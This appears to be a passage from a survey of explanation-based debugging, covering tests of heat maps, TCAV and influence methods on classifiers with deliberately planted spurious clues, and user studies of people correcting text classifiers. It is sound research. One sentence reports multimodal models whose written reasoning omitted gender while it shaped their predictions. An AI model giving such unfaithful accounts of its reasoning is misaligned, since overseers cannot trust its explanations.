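In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 feature attribution methods on image classifiers. Some methods use gradients, and some fit a simple stand-in model, as LIME does. Others modify back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients, to divide the model's output among the pixels. The researchers compared heat maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

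| Bug | How the researchers created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Put all birds against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Maps highlighted the background (0.78–0.98 similarity to the expected map) |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of training labels | An image's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong (0.73–0.99) |
| Damaged parameters | Reset the network's layers one by one, from the top | Maps from several back-propagation methods hardly changed |
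| Unfamiliar input | Gave clothing images to models trained on other images | Maps often resembled those from a model trained on clothing |

The result for wrong labels suggests that heat maps are a poor guide to which labels need checking. Self-influence looked more promising in a small additional test. An annotator working through the training images ranked by self-influence would have had to check 11% of them, on average, to find a given mislabelled image.

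Fifty-four people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three attribution methods tested were 4, 4 and 3 for the clean model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that had learned to recognise each breed by the background of the photographs.

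Participants rejected the other flawed models more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. For example, the mislabelled model in this part of the study had learned from entirely random labels, so its predictions were enough to show that it was useless. The test photographs for the background flaw had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, which left the heat maps as the main evidence. Most participants said that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people can judge dog breeds for themselves, and that they may rely less on predictions in tasks where they can't judge the answers.

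### Known and unknown flaws

A flaw is *known* here if someone already suspects that the model relies on a particular clue and can look for it, and *unknown* if nobody has thought of that clue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model that relies on a hospital's tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. If she knows about the tag, she can examine X-rays that have one. Otherwise she may never look at the right images, or may not realise what they show.

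The researchers planted three clues (a small tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each clue appeared in only one class. To confirm that a model used a clue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how many the model reassigned to the clue's class. They called a model flawed if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and clean if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every clue.

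They tested heat maps, rankings of training images by influence, and a concept method called TCAV. In TCAV, the user collects images that show a concept, such as the tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for these images from those for other images. This gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the model's output for a given class.

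The table shows structural similarity for the hand X-rays, with the range across four heat-map methods.

| Maps compared | Desired score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's map of an image with the clue, and a map of the clue alone | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Flawed and clean models' maps of an image without the clue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Flawed and clean models' maps of an image with the clue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

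Someone who suspected the tag could find it in the flawed model's heat maps, but even someone looking for the blur could not find it there. The clean model's maps also tended to highlight the tag (third row), which creates a risk of false alarms.

The second row represents an unknown flaw, where the developer sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to the flaw. The scores alone only weakly support this conclusion, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which the researchers' rule of thumb counts as weak similarity. The two models' maps therefore differed, but a developer usually has no clean model for comparison and wouldn't know which differences matter.

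TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the flawed model from the clean one. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. The influence rankings could expose the tag only if someone chose a test image that had one. The flawed model's most influential images belonged to the correct class more often. Researchers usually take this as a sign of a good explanation, so the ranking could increase confidence in a flawed model.

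The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate classifiers of dog breeds on the same five-point scale. They warned one group about possible false clues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
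| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV still lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, while the clean model's stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who feels neutral about a model has little reason to repair it.

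Written explanations can also fail to cite subtle clues. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), models that process both images and text often cited the background in their written reasoning when classifying birds. When predicting hair colour, many mentioned gender, but none cited it as a reason.

### Which cases people see

Most experiments show people only cases that contain the flaw. Idahl and colleagues object that a real developer has to find those cases first, which is much of the work. As an example, they took sentences from film reviews and removed every negative one containing the word "movie". BERT, trained on the rest, learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review. On test sentences containing "movie", it was 47.5% accurate, no better than guessing.

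The flaw is easy to see in an explanation, but only if the sentence contains "movie", and fewer than 3.3% of the sentences do. A developer who reads explanations for ten random sentences has at most a 29% chance of seeing one that does, and would have to read about 90 for a 95% chance. Even a developer who sees one may miss the flaw, because a single positive sentence in which "movie" counts as positive could easily look like a harmless oddity.

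Sometimes the clue to a model's error is in the training data rather than in the misclassified image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch on the training images, and so mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM heat map of that sheep could not show the missing patch. The researchers instead found the training image that most influenced the prediction and mapped the pixels that mattered in it, which highlighted the patch. This method is useful for repairing data because it leads directly to the images that need changing, but the sheep classifier is a single example with a conspicuous clue.

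### Heat maps that highlight whatever stands out

The false alarms in the 2022 study suggest that a heat map may highlight a tag simply because the tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 images of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, to half of each in another, and to none in a third. They trained networks on each version and measured how well the networks ranked dogs above cats, where 50% is chance. Networks trained on the first version scored 92% on images watermarked in the same proportions, but 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 89% on both, so only the first group relied on the watermark to tell dogs from cats.

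If heat maps showed what a network had learned, they should have highlighted the watermark much more for the first group. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, using five attribution methods. The ratio was about 2 when a test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of the training data. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the training watermarks had been linked to the label or balanced explained only 2–3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

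They then reversed the colour values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed just as well, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area received without it. A third did so for two of the three groups of networks. This is probably because some methods multiply a pixel's gradient by its value, or by its distance from a baseline of zero, so pixels with high numbers get more attribution whatever the numbers represent.

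A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. Networks that had learned to associate darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles scored 97% on similar images and 64% when lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five explanation methods assigned more importance to lightness in brighter images, even for networks that had never been trained on altered images. The fifth, Deconvolution, responded to the changes only in networks that had learned to use lightness as a clue.

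These results apply to one type of network with default settings. Clark and colleagues also used the absolute size of each attribution, which discards its direction. A watermark that consistently pushes predictions towards "dog" is more suspicious than one that pushes them both ways, and a map that kept the direction might have shown the difference. Even so, many developers look at maps without direction, and would probably conclude that the watermark was a false clue in all three groups.

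In a study with 1,150 online participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) included a control group that saw maps of whatever was visually prominent in each image, regardless of the classifier. This group was worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanation.

### Confirming a suspicion and pooling explanations

Adebayo and colleagues still consider explanations useful for confirming a suspected flaw if the clue is visible. They advise developers to use images that contain the clue and to explain the model's output for the class it is thought to indicate. Given the false alarms, a heat map that highlights the clue is not enough to confirm the flaw. A more direct test, which requires no explanation, is to add the clue to other images and see whether the predictions change. The researchers did this to verify their flawed models. Explanations would therefore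 be most valuable for suggesting flaws that nobody suspects, but they performed worst at this in these experiments.

Explanations may contain information about a flaw even when people can't see it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) is a reply to the 2022 study. The researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models for each planted clue. They used explanations from 70 of each to train a second classifier to tell flawed models from clean ones, then tested it on the rest. With heat maps, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, even when the images lacked the clue and came from classes unrelated to it, and 72–83% accurate on simpler shapes. However, it was trained on dozens of models with the same flaw, which a developer facing an unknown flaw does not have.

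Another approach is to look for patterns across many explanations, as SpRAy does by clustering heat maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, do this for sound:

1. Silence or mask short pieces of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output, and keep only the most important tenth.
2. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
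3. Have a language model condense the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five recurring concepts.
4. Keep the concepts that came from at least three of the six audio models, and give the list to a person to review.

The researchers trained five classifiers, each time pairing one class of sound with an unrelated sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five did significantly worse without the paired sound, which indicated that they had learned to use it. The method identified the paired sound for three of these: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, which used wind to recognise birds, it produced only "continuous sound". None of the paired sounds appeared in the lists for classifiers trained without the pairings, but the recordings used to make those lists did not contain the sounds. The fifth classifier is a better control. Its training recordings paired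 dogs with clocks, but it did not learn to use the clocks, and its list did not include them.

The lists also contained errors, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog. Bolaños and colleagues compared the lists with the clues they had planted, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer who didn't know the clues would pick out the right entry. But a reviewer could question "laughter" in a short list for applause much more easily than a bump in the importance curve of one recording.

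### What a missed flaw does to data repair

Relabelling, deletion and counterexamples can correct a flaw only if someone first recognises that a label or a reason is wrong. The simulated annotators in earlier experiments never had to make this judgement.

A missed flaw can also make the data worse. When an annotator accepts a prediction and its explanation, CAIPI adds the example to the training set unchanged. If that example is a bird against the sky, the set gains one more instance of the false association. False alarms can do harm too. A network may use a watermark only to subtract it from the picture underneath, and Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could reduce its accuracy for no benefit.

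In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), 42 of 70 people using a fairness tool correctly identified the group that a model disadvantaged most, but how well they understood the tool did not predict whether they succeeded. A developer who identifies that group knows where to look for a fault, but may not know what to change, because the training data could have wrong labels, too few examples or a false clue.

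Nobody has to recognise the flaw to use CFKD or to rewrite examples so that their labels reverse. However, CFKD needs a generator that can alter the clue, and rewriting needs editors who leave the clue unchanged.

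## User studies: what happens when people correct text classifiers

In the flaw-detection experiments, people only judged a model, but in the studies below they also corrected one, and researchers measured how well the corrected model performed. All of these models classify text, probably because people without training can easily understand which words a text classifier uses and suggest words to add or remove. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite this reason from Ghai and colleagues' 2021 work on explainable active learning, which falls outside NLP.

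The obvious alternative to correcting explanations is to spend the same time labelling more examples. Few of these studies included that comparison.

### Half an hour of corrections or half an hour of labels

EluciDebug, which Kulesza and colleagues built to test their principles, looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. It sorts messages with a naive Bayes classifier, which picks the folder *c* with the largest value of

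Pr(*c*) × ∏ₙ Pr(*w*ₙ | *c*)^*f*ₙ

Pr(*c*) is the share of the training messages in folder *c*, and *f*ₙ is the number of times the word *w*ₙ occurs in the new message. The program estimates how typical a word is of a folder as

Pr(*w*ₙ | *c*) = (*p*ₙ + *F*ₙ) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

*F*ₙ is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums are over all the words the program uses. The term *p*ₙ is normally 1, so that a word missing from a folder does not get a probability of zero. Users can change *p*ₙ in EluciDebug.

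Suppose the program uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in the hockey folder and 40 times in the baseball folder. "Goalie" occurs twice under hockey and never under baseball. Its probabilities are 3/50 under hockey and 1/50 under baseball, so each "goalie" in a new message triples the odds of hockey. If a user raises *p* for "goalie" under hockey from 1 to 9, its hockey probability becomes 11/58, and each occurrence multiplies the odds by about 9.5.

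Users make this change by dragging a bar, and each word has one bar per folder. They can also add or remove words and undo any change. Another panel explains the prediction for the selected message with a cloud of its words, sized by how strongly they favour one folder, and a chart of the folder sizes. When new labels increase *F*, the program rescales *p* so that the user's adjustment doesn't weaken.

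These corrections change the model's parameters and word list, not the training messages. In naive Bayes, however, this differs little from changing the messages. Raising *p* from 1 to 9 has the same effect on the word probabilities as adding eight more occurrences of "goalie" to the hockey messages.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. The program began with five labelled messages about hockey and five about baseball, and another 1,185 were available to label. Both groups had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible.

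| Average per participant | Corrections and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or reweighted | 61 | – |
| F1 gained per action, selected words | 0.34 points | 0.16 points |
| Final F1, selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The "selected words" rows describe the classifiers that people worked with. These started with the ten words that best separated the two topics, and only the group that could make corrections could change the list. Labelling was quicker, so the labellers took 182 actions in half an hour, while the correction group took about 108. But each of the correction group's actions improved the classifier about twice as much, and that group ended with better classifiers.

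The last row shows the opposite result, with the labellers' classifiers doing better. Kulesza and colleagues trained these new classifiers after the experiment on all the words in the labelled messages, as developers of text classifiers often do. But they used only the labels, so the analysis compared 182 labels with 47 and left out the first group's changes to the words. A classifier with all the words and the corrections might have beaten both, but the researchers did not test one. The 47 labels alone, with all the words, gave a slightly higher score than the same labels with a short word list and 61 corrections.

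The group with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked (15.8 against 10.4 out of 24). Participants had to give the program's reason for filing each of 12 short messages. Most of the difference came from words that happened to occur in the training messages but had no obvious link to a topic. However, the group with explanations had a chart of the program's important words during the test and the labellers did not, so the score partly measures whether people could read the chart. Neither group understood the effect of folder size well. Across both groups, people with higher scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

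### Are the explanations necessary?

EluciDebug's users had both explanations and a richer way to give feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied the two separately. They had 180 crowd workers read 20 emails about hockey or baseball, along with a classifier's predictions. One third gave the classifier no feedback, one third confirmed or corrected each label, and one third named three words per email that should count towards the right sport. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction.

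The classifier, again naive Bayes, had learned from only 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate. After the sessions, the researchers either added the labelled emails to the training data or raised the weight of each named word by 20% for the right sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. Average accuracy rose to 83.6% with labels and to 86.2% with words. Seeing explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points.

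The improvement therefore came from what people already knew about hockey and baseball. About 77% of the words they named were not among the model's top three for that email. EluciDebug's users also added an average of 34.5 words and removed only 8.2. Both classifiers had little training data, and people can suggest useful words for such a classifier without knowing which words it currently uses. They do need to know this to correct a spurious correlation, since nobody would think to object to "Posting" without seeing that the classifier relies on it.

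Smith-Renner and colleagues gave both groups the same emails but did not limit their time, and choosing three words probably takes longer than checking a label. The 2.6-point advantage of words over labels might disappear if the labellers used the extra time to label more emails.

Corrections also have less room to improve a model that is already accurate. A second experiment used a classifier trained on 200 emails that was 94.4% accurate. Even perfect feedback could have added only 5.6 percentage points, less than either kind of feedback added to the weaker classifier. Large gains for a classifier trained on 10 or 16 messages are therefore poor evidence of how much corrections would help one trained on thousands.

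### Removing false clues

Ribeiro and colleagues started with the classifier that used newsgroup headers to separate Christianity from atheism. It had plenty of data but relied on false clues. Ten crowd workers each saw explanations of ten predictions, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words to delete. The researchers deleted each worker's words from the training data and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. Five new workers then corrected each of these, and five more corrected each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers in the third round.

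The workers did not know that the researchers would test the classifiers on a separate set of religious web pages. Accuracy on those pages started at 57.3% and, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report, improved after every round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of workers' time. The classifiers were better when examples were chosen to cover the important words than when they were chosen at random. The three workers behind each final classifier also removed more words, 200 on average compared with 157. Workers largely agreed on which words to remove, with 174 of the 200 chosen by at least half of them.

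This experiment had no group of workers who labelled data. Additional newsgroup posts would have had the same flaw. Labelled web pages might well have helped, but nobody tested how many a worker could label in 11 minutes or how much they would improve the classifier.

Deleting words is harder to apply to a neural network, which can combine words into features of its own. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked crowd workers to judge such features instead. Their networks scanned each text for short phrases and summarised it in 30 numbers, each of which responded to certain phrases. The procedure had four steps:

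1. For each of the 30 features, draw a cloud of the training phrases that activate it most.
2. Ask ten workers which class the phrases suggest, with "it could be either" as an option.
3. Switch the feature off if the majority answer differs from the class that it supports in the network.
4. Retrain only the output layer, on the original training data.

The network computes its class probabilities as softmax((**W** ⊙ **Q**)**f** + **b**), where **f** holds the 30 features, **W** their weights, and **b** a constant for each class. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. **Q** starts as a matrix of ones and multiplies the weights entry by entry, so switching off a feature means replacing its column in **Q** with zeros. This tests whether people can recognise what a network should ignore, but it doesn't repair the training data, which stays the same.

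The table shows F1 averaged over the two classes.

| Training data | Test data | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on religion | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts on religion | Web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Reviews of clothing | Reviews of clothing | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Reviews of clothing | Reviews of music | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The headers had been removed from the newsgroup posts, but many of the phrase clouds for atheism were still full of posters' names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". On average, 14 of the 30 features were switched off based on the workers' answers, and F1 on the web pages rose by almost seven points. The clothing reviews had no such obvious clue. One of the six features switched off there responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in favourable reviews, and the gain on music reviews was less than one point.

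Crowd workers' corrections reduced gender bias in one classifier and increased it in another. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured bias by comparing the error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women with the overall rate, then adding the two differences. For a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, the corrections reduced this gap from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives, while F1 fell by less than two points. For a detector of abusive language, the same procedure increased the gap from 0.232 to 0.303 for false positives and from 0.212 to 0.220 for false negatives. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's later survey nevertheless uses this detector as its example of a conspicuous bug that FIND handles well.

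The instructions told workers not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. But a phrase such as "these girls are terrible" is both abusive and about girls, so workers could reasonably answer "abusive". The feature then stayed on. One annotator later switched off every feature with prominent gender words, whatever else it detected. This reduced the gaps to 0.205 and 0.184, but F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. Even an obvious bug can be hard to fix when one feature responds to both a false clue and a real one, because switching it off removes both.

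### When a sensible correction makes the model worse

Correcting one prediction at a time can make the model worse overall. Wu, Weld and Heer called this risk a *local decision pitfall* in a 2019 study of feature selection in sentiment analysis.

A correction that makes sense for the one review a person saw can remove evidence that is useful for classifying others. Suppose "cheap" occurs in 100 product reviews, 70 unfavourable and 30 favourable. Someone sees a favourable review that the classifier got wrong because of "cheap" and deletes the word from the classifier's features. This may correct the predictions for that review and some of the other 29 favourable ones, but it also removes useful evidence for classifying the 70 unfavourable ones.

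People can also misjudge a feature when they see it across the whole dataset. In a preliminary test of FIND, the researchers switched off the ten features that workers had rated least relevant. F1 rose from 0.732 to 0.743 for restaurant reviews but fell from 0.829 to 0.821 for sorting products into four categories, so the poorly rated features contained some useful information.

If a developer undid every correction that lowered held-out accuracy, they would catch the mistake with "cheap", but they would also undo the successful repair of the religion classifier, because that repair lowered its score on newsgroup posts. EluciDebug reduces the risk of a mistaken correction by showing how many messages contain a word before the user changes it.

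### Corrections that add training examples

Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, used example-based explanations to choose what to add to the training data. Their model was BERT, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It had learned to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. Given "The lawyer was called by the judge", for instance, such a model is likely to accept "The lawyer called the judge". The repair worked as follows:

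1. Choose five validation examples, either at random or because they contain the overlap pattern.
2. For each one, use a fast version of influence functions to find 10 or 20 training examples that should reduce the model's error if they get more weight.
3. Have a person rate, from 1 to 5, how similar each training example is to the validation example. "Similar" means that both contain the same misleading pattern.
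4. Make ten variants of the training example per rating point by substituting synonyms or by translating it into another language and back, and keep its label.
5. Fine-tune the model on the variants.

One expert gave all the ratings. In the comparison condition, every training example automatically got a 5. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is "no", with hand-picked validation examples and 20 training examples for each.

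| The second sentence is made of | Original | No ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the first, in any order | 1.0% | 3.8% | 20.8% |
| A continuous run of words from the first | 1.3% | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the first | 5.7% | 32.3% | 41.6% |

The ratings helped by giving more weight to the examples that contained the pattern, not by adding data, since the automatic 5s produced the maximum of 50 variants of every example. However, guessing would score 50%, and accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is "yes" fell by one to eight points.

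Ratings made little difference when the five validation examples were random, because most of the pairs were hard to compare. Zylberajch and colleagues therefore needed to know about the flaw before they started. Someone with that knowledge could also write counterexamples directly. The experiment did not include a group that did this, or one that spent the same time labeling examples.

People can also write a rule that assigns labels to many texts at once. Yao, Chen and colleagues used such rules in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* to adapt existing classifiers to new kinds of text. Three computer science graduate students read unlabelled texts, gave each a label and looked at a heat map of the words behind the model's prediction. If the heat map looked wrong, they wrote down the pattern and how to fix it.

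One of their examples is the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive", which a sentiment classifier had judged positive. The annotator describes the pattern of a negative word immediately followed by "than" and then a positive word, gives the label "negative", and asks for "distressing" to count for more. A parser turns this explanation into a rule that a program can apply to other sentences. With synonyms allowed, the rule also matches "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". For each matching sentence, the rule supplies a label, which adds training data, and a target for the importance of certain words, which enters the loss as a penalty like the one Ross and colleagues used on images.

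Yao and colleagues compared the rules with ordinary labels that would have taken the same time to produce. They estimated how many texts the annotators could have labelled in that time, drew that many at random and used the dataset's own labels. The table gives the F1 scores of a large version of BERT on the new kind of text. The first two tasks adapt hate-speech detectors, trained on the HatEval and Stormfront datasets, to posts from the social network Gab. The third adapts a classifier of music reviews to film reviews.

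| Feedback used | HatEval to Gab (80 minutes) | Stormfront to Gab (94 minutes) | Music to film (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 41.9 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary labels, simple fine-tuning | 40.7 | 45.0 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary labels, best training method | 43.3 | 48.8 | 89.4 |
| Word-importance targets from rules | 37.5 | 45.7 | 89.4 |
| Targets and labels from rules | 46.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| All available labels | 52.5 | 53.8 | 94.4 |

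With both kinds of information, the rules beat the best use of ordinary labels by 0.9 to 3.4 points, although the 2.8-point lead in the first column was not statistically significant. The word-importance targets, which directly correct explanations, did no better on their own than the best use of ordinary labels on any task.

Most of the improvement came from the added data. With a smaller version of BERT, training only on the labels from rules raised F1 from 29.5 to 45.1 on the first task and from 42.1 to 49.0 on the second. Adding the targets raised these scores to 46.6 and 51.1. Each rule could match many texts. In 80 minutes, the annotators wrote 34 explanations, which labelled 329 posts. In the film-review task, 29 explanations written in 15 minutes labelled 1,308 sentences.

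Some features of the comparison favoured the rules. For hate speech, the annotators wrote rules only for hateful posts, and the researchers added 1,400 or 1,600 random posts that they assumed were harmless. Ordinary labelling got no such addition, and its random sample would have contained few hateful posts because they are a small minority on Gab. The time limits also seem to leave out the work of two other annotators, who checked each explanation. At the average speeds that Yao and colleagues report, labelling 212 posts, inspecting their heat maps and writing 34 explanations takes about 74 of the recorded 80 minutes. Label quality favoured ordinary labelling, which used the dataset's own labels, while only about three quarters of the rules' labels for hate speech were correct.

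### What the same minutes are worth

Only the experiments with EluciDebug and with written rules gave correcting explanations and labelling the same amount of time, and only the EluciDebug experiment used human participants for both. These experiments do not show that correcting explanations is generally a better use of time than labelling. EluciDebug's users did better when the classifier was limited to a short word list, but the labellers did better when it could use every word. Written rules did better than labelling, but mainly because the rules produced more labels.

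Whether correcting a classifier works better than labelling more examples depends on how many examples each correction affects. Labelling is hard to beat when a label takes ten seconds and the labelled texts resemble those the model will see in use. Corrections work better when a single one applies to hundreds of texts, when useful examples are so rare that a random sample would contain few, or when the only texts available to label contain the same false clue as the training data.

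In that last case, the most informative comparison would be with labels from the setting where the model will be used. Yao and colleagues found that labelling a post for hate speech took 12 seconds. At that rate, a person could label 55 examples in the 11 minutes spent on each of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers, or fewer if web pages take longer to read. It is unclear whether 55 labelled web pages would improve the religion classifier as much as deleting 200 words, but a developer needs some labelled pages anyway to test the repair.

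## User studies: how reliable corrections are and how correcting affects people

A mistaken correction that applies to hundreds of texts does damage in all of them. Corrections therefore need checking like any other data, and collecting them also requires people who are willing to keep giving them.

### What people choose to correct

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) let people comment freely on a model's explanations. Thirty-six crowd workers trained a logistic regression to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve only labeled cases, 12 also saw the model's prediction, and 12 saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that affected it most. Each person judged 20 cases for a barely trained model and 20 for one already trained on about 200 labels. The program selected cases where the model's prediction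 was uncertain.

The people with charts wrote 258 comments on them. About 45% were unusable, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement. The other 142 fell into six groups:

| What the comment asked for or discussed | Comments |
|---|---|
| More or less weight for a feature | 81 |
| Removing a feature, adding one or reversing its effect | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing features | 12 |
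| Combining features (working hours matter less in farming) | 10 |
| How the weights add up to a prediction | 6 |
| Changes in the explanations over time | 5 |

People commented on one to four features at a time, with a median of one. They picked out whatever surprised them, such as a large weight on being married, and only one person asked for a feature the chart didn't show. Silence about a feature is therefore weak evidence that someone approves of it. CAIPI in effect treats silence as approval, because its altered copies keep every part the annotator did not mark.

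CAIPI also requires feedback that a feature is irrelevant, and at most 28 of the comments gave it. The most common request was for a feature to count "somewhat less", which isn't precise enough for a developer to know how many counterexamples to add. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite this study as evidence that lay people are bad at adjusting weights numerically. The evidence is indirect, since participants typed comments and had no sliders for setting weights. They rarely gave amounts, but nobody measured how well they would have chosen them.

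Explanations also affected the labels, and the effect depended on how much people knew, which Ghai and colleagues measured with 20 practice cases. Seeing the chart as well as the prediction, rather than the prediction alone, helped people who had done well in practice label more accurately. It made the others less accurate and more likely to accept the model's wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people's judgement stays too close to the first answer they see. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 12 people. But it would be a serious problem for debugging, since the least knowledgeable annotators would tend to confirm the model's mistakes.

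The labels were also poor. Only 54–59% of those given to the better-trained model were correct, depending on the group, because that model selected the hardest cases for labeling.

### Combining several people's corrections

Asking several people helps if they make different mistakes. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, as with the hard income cases, the majority is right 59% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all five share a misconception.

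Studies differ in how many people decide on or check each correction. FIND took the majority answer of ten workers, Ribeiro and colleagues let a single worker delete a word, and Yao and colleagues had two other people check each written rule. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend using collective feedback and letting people review their corrections before the developer applies them. For crowd workers, they also list entry requirements, a training phase and obvious questions that catch inattentive workers.

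A vote requires everyone to answer the same question. FIND's workers did, but free comments like those on the income model are hard to count, because one person objects to marital status, another objects to age, and neither addresses the other's objection. A developer could collect free comments first and then ask everyone about each feature mentioned.

People's feedback can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Ghai and colleagues note that people differ over whether a model may fairly use a demographic feature such as sex. A majority vote would settle this without showing that the minority was wrong, so someone has to take responsibility for the decision. Feedback can also conflict with the training examples, for instance when an annotator rejects a word that predicts the labels well. The word's link to the labels may be the spurious correlation the developer is looking for, or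 the annotator may be wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list both kinds of conflict as open problems. One possible compromise is to weight counterexamples by how many people agreed on them.

### Correcting a face detector in six seconds

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of correction quality. It reports two experiments with 713 participants in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed which region had led a classifier to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face, and could not resize it. There was no classifier, so the researchers controlled every error. A wrong box either covered a quarter of the face or missed it completely.

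The researchers tested whether the order of the errors affects the corrections. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. The researchers then pretended to update the model with everyone's feedback. In the second session, 60% of the boxes were right for every group, so accuracy appeared to rise, stay constant or fall.

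The table gives either averages over all three groups or the range of the group averages. Overlap is the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered. Agreement is the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covered.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, all images | 0.75–0.76 | 0.78 |
| Overlap, easy images | 0.88 | 0.89 |
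| Overlap, difficult images | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Overlap when the model's box was right | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Overlap when the model's box was wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Agreement when the model's box was right | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Agreement when the model's box was wrong | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Rated accuracy and trust, out of 7 | 3.06–3.13 | 3.34–3.43 |

The feedback was satisfactory on easy images but less so on difficult ones, though Pesenti and colleagues consider it satisfactory in general. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were perfect, 20% covered a quarter of the face and 20% missed it, so accepting every box unchanged would have given an average overlap of 0.65. After people's corrections, the average overlap on difficult images was 0.62. People raised the average overlap of the wrong boxes from 0.125 to roughly 0.55, but they also moved correct boxes off the face, which lowered the average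 overlap of those boxes from 1 to 0.67. Training on these corrections would have replaced one set of errors with another. Letting people answer "not sure" might have prevented some of this damage.

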